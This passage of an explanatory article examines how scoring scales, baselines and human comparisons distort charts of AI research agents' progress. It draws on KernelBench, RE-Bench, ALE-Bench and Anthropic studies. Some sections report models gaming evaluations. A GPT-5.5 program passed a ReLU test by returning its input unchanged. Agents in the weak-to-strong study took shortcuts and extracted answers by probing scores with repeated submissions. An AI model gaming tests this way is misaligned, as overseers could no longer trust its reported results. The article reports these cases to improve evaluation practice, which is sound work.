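| Baseline 50, reference 100 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

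The second row uses the starting program and the expert's solution. The third might come from an evaluator who tuned the starting program for an afternoon and got it to 58. The last row gives the share of the starting program's errors that the agent removed. The program lost 50 points at the start and 36 at the end, a cut of 28%. A developer could truthfully report the same program as a 28% cut in errors or as three times the expert's improvement.

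The formula also works when lower scores are better. If an error rate falls from 0.50 to 0.36 and the expert reached 0.40, both differences are negative and the result is again 1.4. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the formula to put Kaggle competitions with different measures on one scale, where a do-nothing submission scores 0, the gold-medal threshold scores 100, and agents that beat the threshold score above 100.

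A linear scale preserves the relative sizes of a single curve's steps, and therefore its shape. But the shape changes if the evaluator counts every score below the baseline as 0. With a baseline of 58, the invented run's curve would then be flat for six hours and wouldn't show the rise from 50 to 58, which is more than half of the total improvement. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) avoids this by using a third fixed point below the baseline, the score of a model that has learned nothing, so that submissions worse than the baseline still get different scores.

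### Weak baselines and narrow gaps

A speedup grows in direct proportion to the baseline's running time, so a weak baseline inflates it. If a program takes 100 seconds and an agent gets it down to 20, the speedup is 5×. But if a standard compiler setting alone would have cut the time to 40 seconds, the agent's speedup over that setting is only 2×.

A weaker baseline moves every normalised score towards 1, so agents that fall short of the reference look better, those that beat it look worse, and the differences between agents shrink. For example, lowering the baseline from 50 to 40 raises the normalised score of an agent with a raw score of 55 from 0.5 to 0.75, but lowers the invented run's final score from 1.4 to 1.2.

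A better baseline affects scores more on some tasks than on others. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scored each agent by the share of running time it saved. Switching to a baseline with an improved configuration but no new code lowered the agents' average scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. But changing only the build and runtime settings of GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, made the same code run at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed.

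A narrow gap between baseline and reference magnifies noise, because the formula divides the noise by the gap too. Noise of 2 raw points becomes 0.04 on a scale from 50 to 100, 0.2 on a scale from 50 to 60, and 1.0 on a scale from 58 to 60. The baseline and reference scores are also noisy. If the evaluator measures each once and the true gap is 2 points, the reference will come out below the baseline about a quarter of the time, and higher raw scores will then get lower normalized scores.

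*AgentHPOBench* limits each task's score to between −1 and 1 to reduce the influence of narrow gaps, but this also hides differences between agents. Three of its agents average exactly −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so all their results are at the lower limit and the scores don't show which did worst.

The same benchmark also reports each result as a percentage of the published one, which in effect makes 0 the baseline. Random search scores 62.6% by this measure and −0.034 on the normalised scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 79.5% and 0.407. Random search therefore looks almost two thirds as good as the published work when measured by percentage, but slightly worse than no tuning on the normalised scale.

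### Three ways to plot a running time

Some scales also bend the curve. Suppose an agent halves a program's running time once an hour.

| Running time | Speedup | Share of time saved | Doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 12.5 seconds | 8 | 0.875 | 3 |

The agent's progress seems to accelerate when plotted as speedup and slow down when plotted as time saved. On the logarithmic scale in the last column, it climbs steadily. Someone who pays for computing time might prefer the share of time saved, because the first halving saves 50 seconds and the third only 12.5. Someone who wants a server to handle more requests might prefer the speedup.

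The choice of scale can also change a ranking. In Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved more running time on average than Claude Opus 5.5 (67.4% against 59.4%), but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup (3.94× against 3.83×). The provider's safety system had stopped three of Opus's runs, which Liu and colleagues counted as failures. On the time-saved scale, a failed task loses up to 1 point, and other tasks can't make up for it because none can score above 1. On the speedup scale, a few very large gains can compensate for a failure.

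On AutoLab's attention task, described in the first section, the starting program took about 750 milliseconds. Three models reduced that to between 50 and 80, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18. The drop from 80 to 18 takes up only 8% of the height of Opus's curve on a linear axis, but 40% on a logarithmic one. The late improvements that separated Opus from the other models are therefore much easier to see on the logarithmic axis.

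### Credit beyond the reference

Scales also differ in how they treat an agent that beats the reference. It helps to measure progress in reference gaps, written u, so that u is 0 at the baseline, 1 at the reference and 2 at twice the reference's improvement. On a linear scale, u is the normalised score z. On a logarithmic scale for running times, it is

u = log(m_b / m) / log(m_b / m_r),

where m, m_b and m_r are the running times of the agent's program, the baseline and the reference. The table shows how four scoring rules convert u into a score.

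| Progress in reference gaps (u) | Capped at the reference | AutoLab's log scale | Clipped at three gaps | AutoResearchExam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.91 |

A capped score counts gains only up to the reference. With a baseline of 50 and a reference of 60, the invented run would reach 1 at hour 6 and stay there, so the curve would not show the improvement at hour 8.

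AutoLab uses two of these rules. On tasks with a bounded measure of quality, it uses a linear score that reaches its cap of 1 when a model matches the human solution. On speed tasks, it divides the logarithmic u by two and caps the result at 1, so matching the human solution earns 0.5. The human solution to the attention task is 7.5 times as fast as the starting program, so full marks require a program 7.5 times as fast as the human solution, which would run in about 13 milliseconds. A time of 18 milliseconds earns about 0.93, and the models that stopped between 50 and 80 milliseconds earn 0.67 to 0.56. Because matching the human solution earns different scores on the two kinds of task, a model's average over all 36 tasks doesn't show how often it beat that solution.

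AutoResearchExam has no cap. Bespoke Labs converts progress into a reward with

reward = b₀ + (1 − b₀) × u / (1 + u),

where b₀ is the reward for the baseline, usually 0. (Some tasks reserve rewards from 0 to 0.1 for even weaker programs.) With b₀ at 0, a strong reference earns 0.5. The reward approaches 1 as u grows, and reaches it only if the measure has a best possible value and the agent attains it. Each further gain in u counts for less. A small step at the reference earns a quarter as much as the same step at the baseline, so a steady improvement in u appears as a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

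The calculation of u depends on the kind of measure:

- For measures without limits in either direction, such as the return in a game, u is the linear score, with negative values counted as 0.
- For positive measures without an upper limit, such as speedup, u is log₂(1 + z), where z is the linear score.
- For measures with a best possible value, such as accuracy, u is log(d₀/d) / log(d₀/d_ref), where d₀, d and d_ref are the distances from the best value at the baseline, the agent's score and the reference. Negative values again count as 0.

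The last rule gives more weight to late gains, so the curve levels off less. With a baseline accuracy of 0.10 and a reference of 0.85, going from 0.10 to 0.20 adds about 0.06 to the reward, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 adds about 0.12. Bespoke Labs justifies this by saying that progress is usually harder near the top. For the invented run, scored out of 100 with a reference of 60, the rewards at hours 1, 3, 6 and 8 would be 0.15, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.60.

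The models are ranked by the area under the curve, which is calculated directly from the rewards. A different set of maps could therefore change the ranking even if every submission stayed the same.

### Averages that fall to zero

Many charts combine several benchmarks into one score. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored each training method by the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on several benchmarks. Each share is

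closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is the linear score with perfection as the reference. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 closes 10% of the gap, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 closes half of it.

The geometric mean of k shares is the k-th root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 0.53. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to reward methods that improve scores on all the benchmarks.

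The rule keeps a curve at zero until some method improves results on every benchmark, and the curve can then jump. If the third benchmark's share rises from 0 to 1%, the score goes from 0 to 0.19. If that benchmark has 200 examples and a baseline of 50%, one standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, or 7% of the gap. A lucky result of that size would lift the score from 0 to 0.36. A sudden rise early in such a curve may reflect only a small change on the weakest benchmark, which a chart of the separate benchmarks would show.

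### Pass marks that tie the best agents

Pass/fail scoring is the extreme case, with only two possible scores. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that many benchmarks stop separating the best agents because of their scoring rules, even when the tasks are still hard enough. The paper re-scores published runs from eight benchmarks. Five of these had results on a continuous scale, so it could apply several scoring rules to the same runs.

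To compare the rules, they counted how many groups of agents each rule could tell apart among the top ten. Going down the ranking, they started a new group whenever an agent did significantly worse than the current group's leader. They tested for significance by shuffling the agents' names within each task to see how large a difference chance could produce, and held the risk of any false split to about 5%.

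| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups, official score | Groups, pass/fail | Groups, capped | Groups, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

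(SWE-fficiency had only seven models. METR and MLE-bench officially use pass/fail scores, and METR's published results stop at the reference.)

The clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, whose official score, the average performance in 40 contests, separates the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became a single group. Adding partial credit for runs below the median didn't separate them again. Keeping the pass mark and adding credit only for the margin above it restored all three groups, so the pass/fail score had lost information about how far runs exceeded the median. With only 40 tasks, Dong and colleagues are confident of at least two groups but less sure of the third.

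The usual remedy is a harder test. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the newer top ten into two groups, but it gave 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 a zero on every contest. A chart of progress over time would stay flat at zero for those models and then rise suddenly. The graded score separated both older and newer models into groups. Dong and colleagues estimated the release dates of 63 of the 95 newer models, but the newer top ten split the same way when they used only the 32 models with verifiable dates.

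The researchers also looked at measurements that the tests discard. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. Of the benchmark's 89 tasks, 18 have tests of this kind. The researchers re-ran 13 of them with four models, changing the tests only to print the measurement. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, three of the models passed on every run, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9× and the other two had 1.3×.

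Pass/fail scores also leave out the agents' token use and cost. Six of the tied top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 recorded their token use, and the median number of tokens per run varied among them by a factor of 7.3. For the four with list prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting cost on its own axis, as a cost-accuracy frontier does. When they combined quality and cost into one score for ALE-Bench and varied the weight on cost, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models swapped places.

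### The argument for a logarithm

For positive quantities such as running speed or contest points, Dong and colleagues propose

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_b) / log(J_r/J_b))),

where J, J_b and J_r are the results of the agent, the baseline and the reference, and G is 1 for a valid solution and 0 otherwise.

They derive the logarithm from two requirements. A change of units, say from runs per minute to runs per hour, shouldn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_b. And credit should add up when improvements multiply, so that doubling the speed and then tripling it earns the same as a sixfold gain:

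f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of log x. Choosing the multiple so that the reference scores 1 gives the formula above, before the limits at 0 and 3 are applied.

The first requirement is hard to dispute, but the second is a value judgement. The share of time saved is also independent of units, but it gives 0.5 for the first halving of time and adds 0.25 for the next, which matches the savings of someone who pays by the second. The limit of 3 also breaks the second requirement, because a run beyond three gaps scores no higher after a further doubling.

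A logarithmic scale is also useful when averaging over many tasks, because it helps keep a few of them from dominating the result. The contest score on one ALE-Bench problem spans four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total score on a linear scale, compared with 11% for the top 5% with the log-ratio.

The log-ratio also has trouble with narrow gaps. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's speedup was only 1.001, so doubling the speed would count as log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693 reference gaps. Without a limit, this one task would make up a third of the total score. The limit of 3 reduces the task's weight, but a program only 0.3% faster than the baseline would still earn the maximum, and timing noise can easily be larger than that. Dong and colleagues therefore left out the 68 of 498 tasks where the expert's speedup was below 1.2.

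Graded credit didn't help everywhere. On MLE-bench, medals separated the top ten into four groups, but the graded score separated them into only three, because extreme values in some Kaggle measures added noise. On METR's tasks, few runs beat the reference, so there was little margin to credit. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference helped most. The official score is continuous, but it could not separate any of the seven models because it is a harmonic mean, which a few failed tasks can dominate. The method of averaging can therefore matter as much as the scale.

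Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found that none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified had one. In that benchmark, agents repair real software and tests check the repairs. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that the benchmark had accepted. Neighbouring agents at the top typically differ by less than half a percentage point, so ranking them would require better tests or more tasks.

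### GPU speedups that shrank

Several speedups claimed for automatically written GPU code later shrank. Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model tries to write a faster replacement for code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. GPT-5.5's programs ran at 1.43 times PyTorch's speed on average (geometric mean) under the usual rules, but at 0.88 times under corrected rules.

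The larger correction was to the baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch uses them fully for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user changes one setting. KernelBench had left that setting off, so a model's program could turn it on, call Nvidia's own library and appear far faster than PyTorch. Any PyTorch user could get the same speed with one line of code.

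The second correction was to the tests, which had used only positive numbers. One problem asks for a fast version of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5's program returned the input unchanged whenever its dimensions matched those of the test data, and scored a speedup of 374×. That false result adds about 6% to a geometric mean over 100 problems, whereas it would add 3.7 to an ordinary average. The new tests include negative numbers, so a program that returns its input unchanged now fails.

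On chains of several operations, the better baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the new tests cut it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The new tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the better baseline then cut it to 0.90×.

For the 0.88 result, the models wrote each program in one go, without running it, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one of five. An agent that can time and revise its program for hours would probably do better. The result also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, and GPT-5.5 still reached 1.63× on chains of operations. Zhang and colleagues expect that a stronger baseline, using PyTorch's automatic compiler, would have widened the gap on the more complex problems.

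*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster GPU code and initially reported an average speedup of 17.7× on KernelBench. The benchmark timed only one of the GPU's work queues, and 82 of the 250 programs had moved work to other queues, so that work was not counted. With the timing corrected, the average speedup was 3.12× and the median was 1.42×. The largest speedup, 120×, accounts for about 15% of the corrected average.

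On the *CUDA-L1* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an outside tester also complained about poor baselines. Some programs had gained speed by turning on PyTorch features that the baseline left off. After removing these advantages and the timing errors, the tester found speedups below 1.5× on five randomly chosen problems. The developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines, two of which the table lists below the original baseline.

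| Baseline | Mean, all problems | Median, all problems | Median, single operations | Median, whole networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch as supplied | 3.12× | 1.42× | 1.28× | 1.94× |
| PyTorch with automatic compilation | 2.77× | 1.72× | 1.99× | 1.68× |
| CUDA graphs (launching many steps at once) | 2.81× | 1.20× | 1.38× | 1.08× |

Automatic compilation is harder to beat as a baseline on whole networks but easier on single operations, so changing the baseline for the whole benchmark can raise some speedups and lower others. Comparing each program with the fastest baseline for that problem would be stricter.

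The measured speedup also depends on the GPU. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran the same correct programs on several kinds of GPU. For a typical program, the speedup on the most favourable GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on the least favourable. The share of programs that were slower than PyTorch was 18% on one kind of GPU and 76% on another.

### What to print beside the scale

Readers need to know where the baseline came from to interpret a normalised score. AutoLab's starting programs are deliberately slow, whereas a researcher who wants to show a new advance would start from the best existing method. The same agent could score far above 1 when the baseline is a slow program and close to 0 when it is the best existing method. Some charts use a human result as the baseline, and readers need to know where that came from too.

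The date of the baseline and reference matters because software and hardware improve. Dong and colleagues recommend dating both and keeping them fixed, so that old and new versions of a benchmark can share a scale. Running times also depend on the machine, so the evaluator should keep the dated programs and time them again on the computer that runs the agent's program. *AgentHPOBench* remeasures its baseline for each training budget, because the same settings give different results with more training.

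The chart should also show how much effort went into tuning the baseline, for example whether someone tried the standard compiler settings and for how long. Scoring the unmodified programs can catch measurement errors. Liu and colleagues did this for all 32 of their programs and got speedups between 0.923× and 1.017×, close to the correct value of 1. This check would not reveal a badly tuned baseline, because an untuned program would pass it too.

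Raw units let readers judge whether a gain is large enough to matter. *AIM* reports beating its strongest rival by 1.6 percentage points on AutoLab's system tasks. On AutoLab's logarithmic scale, a 1.6-point gain means the program runs about 8% faster if the human solution is 10 times as fast as the starting program, and about 16% faster if the human solution is 100 times as fast. For the invented run, the label could read: "0 is the untuned starting program (50 out of 100) and 1 is the expert's solution (60), both measured in March 2026. The agent finished at 1.4 (64 out of 100)."

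## Drawing human performance on the same chart

So far, the chart in the invented example has shown the human expert's score as a horizontal line at 60. Suppose this expert worked for five hours, spent most of the first two hours reading the code, and then improved the program quickly.

| Hour | Agent's best score | Expert's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 |
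| 4 | 58 | 59 |
| 5 | 58 | 60 |
| 6 | 63 | 60 (stopped) |
| 8 | 64 | 60 (stopped) |

A chart with two full curves shows the agent ahead for three hours, the expert ahead at hours 4 and 5, and the agent ahead again from hour 6. A horizontal line at 60 hides the agent's early lead, because the agent's curve stays below the line until hour 6. A single point at hour 5 correctly shows that the expert was ahead then, but gives no information about earlier hours. If the chart-maker puts the point at hour 0 instead, the agent seems to start from the expert's solution and add 4 points, when it actually started at 50 and gained 14.

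Full human curves are expensive to produce because evaluators have to score each person's work throughout the session, and they need enough people to represent experts in general. Many evaluators plot only a line or a point instead, so readers have to check the text to learn how the person worked.

### The conditions behind a human score

People sometimes get more time than the agents they are compared with. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark from April 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. People with PhDs in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that the people had four times as long as the agent, and that their score was the best of three attempts. joelbkr also accepts that the extra time may have been reasonable then, because the best models stopped improving after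 a few hours. A horizontal line at the human score would not show the extra time or that the score was the best of three attempts.

A person's familiarity with the task also affects how long it takes. METR describes its human times as those of someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who had maintained the invented program for years might have reached a score of 60 within an hour. That would move the expert's curve to the left without changing the horizontal line.

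METR also paid people extra for speed or success, according to the blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. Pay matters especially on open-ended tasks, which have no natural finishing point. The invented expert may have stopped at 60 because another point wasn't worth another hour. A bonus for each extra point could have raised the line.

Human baselines also differ in the tools people may use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR's baseline comes from experienced professionals with the same tools as the agents, while its own describes a typical AI researcher working without AI. A language model estimated the WeirdML times, whereas METR measured people doing the tasks. On some of METR's tasks, people could also use language models. AI help makes people faster, which shortens the time horizon of any agent compared with them. It also makes the baseline go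 out of date, since the same person might do better with next year's model.

Some reference scores don't correspond to a definite amount of effort. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full production training, closed 72%. That 72% could be drawn as a horizontal line on the chart, but it has no natural place on the time axis. The production training also had aims beyond these ten behaviours, so the two scores don't reflect equal effort on the same task.

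### RE-Bench and its 32-hour humans

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, has full curves for both people and agents. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks. One task is to repair a partly scrambled language model, and another is to get GPT-3.5, an older model, to solve programming-contest problems in Rust. For the human curve, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

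With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to METR's paper on the benchmark. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents ran on models available at the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024, Neev Parikh of METR explains how the researchers extended the human curve to 32 hours, although no expert worked on a task for that long. They drew four eight-hour attempts at the same task by different people and kept the best score. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results.

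Suppose six experts each spend eight hours on the invented task and score 54, 56, 58, 60, 62 and 70. The best-of-k calculation gives these points for the human curve:

| Total human hours | Attempts combined | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 2 | 63.3 |
| 32 | 4 | 67.2 |

The human curve rises by 7 points between 8 and 32 hours, although everyone stopped after 8 hours. Much of the rise comes from the expert who scored 70, who is in 10 of the 15 possible groups of four. RE-Bench had about ten attempts per task, so the top attempt on each task would be in about 40% of the groups of four.

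One person who worked for 32 hours would remember what had failed on the first day and might do better than the best of four people working separately, but might also do worse if they were a weak programmer. The 32-hour figure shows what an employer could expect from hiring four experts for a day each and keeping the best program. It doesn't show how much one expert would gain from a longer project.

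METR applied the same rule to the agents, but copies of one agent all have the same ability, so their results differ only by chance. Four experts also differ in skill, so keeping the best result favours the most skilled. Part of the experts' lead at 32 hours may therefore come from this variation in skill.

Agents could also split eight hours into sixteen 30-minute runs, which Parikh says worked much better for all of the models than a single eight-hour run. The agents' score at eight hours can therefore come from sixteen fresh starts, while the human score comes from one continuous attempt. Stronger models can make better use of a long run. On *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in one 12-hour run than in the best of six two-hour runs.

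The agents' fourfold lead at two hours should also be read with care. According to Parikh, the human score at two hours came from the opening part of eight-hour attempts. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, notes that people achieved little in that period because they were still getting familiar with the task. Someone with only two hours would probably have read less and tried a quick improvement sooner. A ratio can also be large when both scores are small. On a normalised scale, 0.20 is four times 0.05, but the difference is only 0.15.

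METR chose time for the horizontal axis because it was the simplest quantity to hold equal for people and agents. With a dollar axis, METR would have had to vary spending on labour and computing separately, which is difficult because every extra condition means paying more experts. But equal time doesn't always mean equal computing. Labenz observes that agents with 64 hours came close to experts with eight, and Parikh replies that those agents had used far more processor time.

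### Where agents stand now

The 2024 comparison no longer describes the best agents. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

METR's recent judgements rest largely on other tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong results on the same task were a main reason METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. People still do better on some work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments.

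When people do most of their research with AI, a separate human curve becomes less informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

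Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than one between an expert's old result and a new agent, because it doesn't favour either group in skill, time or task. But no group worked without a model, so the pilot measures the difference between the two models and can't show how much either one helped. An axis of active human time also leaves out hours when the AI works unattended, so it measures savings in people's time rather than in clock time.

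### Seven days of human work at hour zero

Anthropic's April 2026 study compares the results of nine agents with a single human result. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's answers. Wen and colleagues chose this problem because it mirrors the difficulty of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. In the main experiment, the strong model had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

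The study's 0-to-1 score is called the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and training the strong model on correct answers would make it right 80% of the time. A score of 0.23 then means 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours. The agents could invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones, so the two groups weren't doing quite the same job. A team of people with 800 hours and permission to try anything might have scored considerably higher than 0.23.

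On the published charts, the human result is a grey square at 0 hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the work. On an axis of total working hours, the square would be about a seventh of the way along the agents' 800 hours. A reader could then compare equal amounts of labour by reading the agents' score at 112 hours instead of 800. On a calendar axis, the human work would take up the first seven days and the agents' work the next five.

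The square isn't the score of the agents' first attempt, although its position suggests that they started from the best human method. Anthropic's summary adds to this impression by saying that each agent progressed "from the human baseline" and by giving the agents' time as "five further days". In the paper, Wen and colleagues say that the agents had access to the code for the human baselines, along with general tools for training models, so they could build on the human work from the first hour. But the agents were free to choose their own methods, and the paper describes no requirement to begin with the best human one.

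The captions also describe the square differently, as the baseline implementation of a method from a 2023 paper in one and as the strongest human baseline in another. Both could be true if that method was the best of the four, but readers can learn only from the second description that the square represents a week of tuning.

The agents' lines also reflect human work. The researchers built the tests and suggested a different research direction to each agent, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents, which worked without these suggestions, scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score of 0.23. The two teams' scores differed by about 0.3, which is more than the human score itself. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference.

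### Transfer tests and disqualified shortcuts

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that allowing unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set. To check whether the gains were real, they tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. That method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker at judging code than mathematics. The 0.97 on the original task does not reliably predict how a method will do on other tasks.

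A trial on a production model was less successful. Using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the researchers gained only 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, which scored 0.97, but the paper identifies it as a different method, which scored 0.78 on the original task. The tested method needs the strong model to have clear preferences of its own before training, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would have helped.

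Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also identified which language model had written each program and which models tended to be right.

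Another shortcut was to work out correct answers from the scores. An agent changed its prediction for only one test example and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Five answers add little to the score on a large test set, but with unlimited submissions the same method could have revealed every answer in the set.

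Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't explain the 0.97. But none of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Such shortcuts can also pass a test on new examples, since some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the harder test questions. The transfer results are safer evidence because the agents had developed those two methods on chat data, where the shortcuts for mathematics and coding would have been useless.

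### Thirty human ideas without a time axis

For their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for correcting unwanted behaviour in small models. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the study's ten behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own.

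The human ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times from different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents passed that idea after 6.4 hours on average.

A line shows the agents' best valid score over time, and the human ideas appear in a shaded strip, arranged by score. The caption explains that their horizontal position has no meaning. Using a separate strip avoids the false impression that a point at hour 0 can give. Ideas that damaged the model's other abilities count as 0 and have hollow markers, with dashed lines showing what they would otherwise have scored.

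These zeros affect the 6.4-hour average because, for some behaviours, every human idea scored 0, so the agents only had to find one valid method that scored above 0. On the four behaviours where a valid human idea scored above 0, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. If both averages use the same crossing times, the other three behaviours took about 3.5 hours on average. The 8.6-hour average is a better guide to how long the agents needed to beat a human idea that worked.

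At the crossing, the agents and the people had worked for about the same number of hours. Five agents running for 6.4 hours use 32 agent-hours, and 28 people working for up to eight hours each, spread over seven behaviours, spend at most 32 hours per behaviour. But the agents had tested many more ideas. If a search tries 150 methods in 48 hours at an even pace, it has scored 20 of them after 6.4 hours, while the people averaged about four ideas per behaviour.

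The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether the human figure is an average or a best result. In its summary, Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the proposals of six researchers closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal therefore closed about 71% of the gap if that is a relative difference, or about 65% if it means percentage points, and both figures are far above the human average.

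### Why the August comparison is indirect

Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. An agent could see that its first method had failed and try another. Under the rules set for the humans, the invented agent would have stopped after its first attempt, with a score of 52. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores (see the section on the best-so-far line). Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, and that people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and reason to develop better ideas.

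Losing even part of the feedback seems to hurt performance. When the five agents working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They could still see their own scores, whereas the human researchers saw no scores at all. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

A direct comparison would give people the same scoring system the agents had. It would show how much of the agents' lead comes from feedback and how much from the quality of their ideas. Each method took about 30 minutes to train, so a researcher with one processor could test at most 16 ideas in an eight-hour day, and fewer allowing for time to think and score.

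Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods at a scale people can't match, and people would then refine the best ones. The study supports the agents' part most clearly, since the agents tested many methods and beat every human idea. People had also vetted the benchmarks, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate before admitting it.

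Another experiment tested whether agents do better when a person chooses the direction. Agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, with similar results. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help either. In the April study, distinct starting directions produced much better results, but those agents had no shared literature review to begin from.

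The 30 runs without a human idea still drew on human work. Before each search, four other agents surveyed the published research, and 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy then followed a single published technique. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that the experiment tests only whether a new idea from one researcher helps agents that have already read the literature, not whether human ideas help at all.

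The study has no evidence yet for the last step, in which people refine what the agents found. Testing it would require giving researchers the agents' best methods and comparing the researchers' improvements with those the agents make in the same time.
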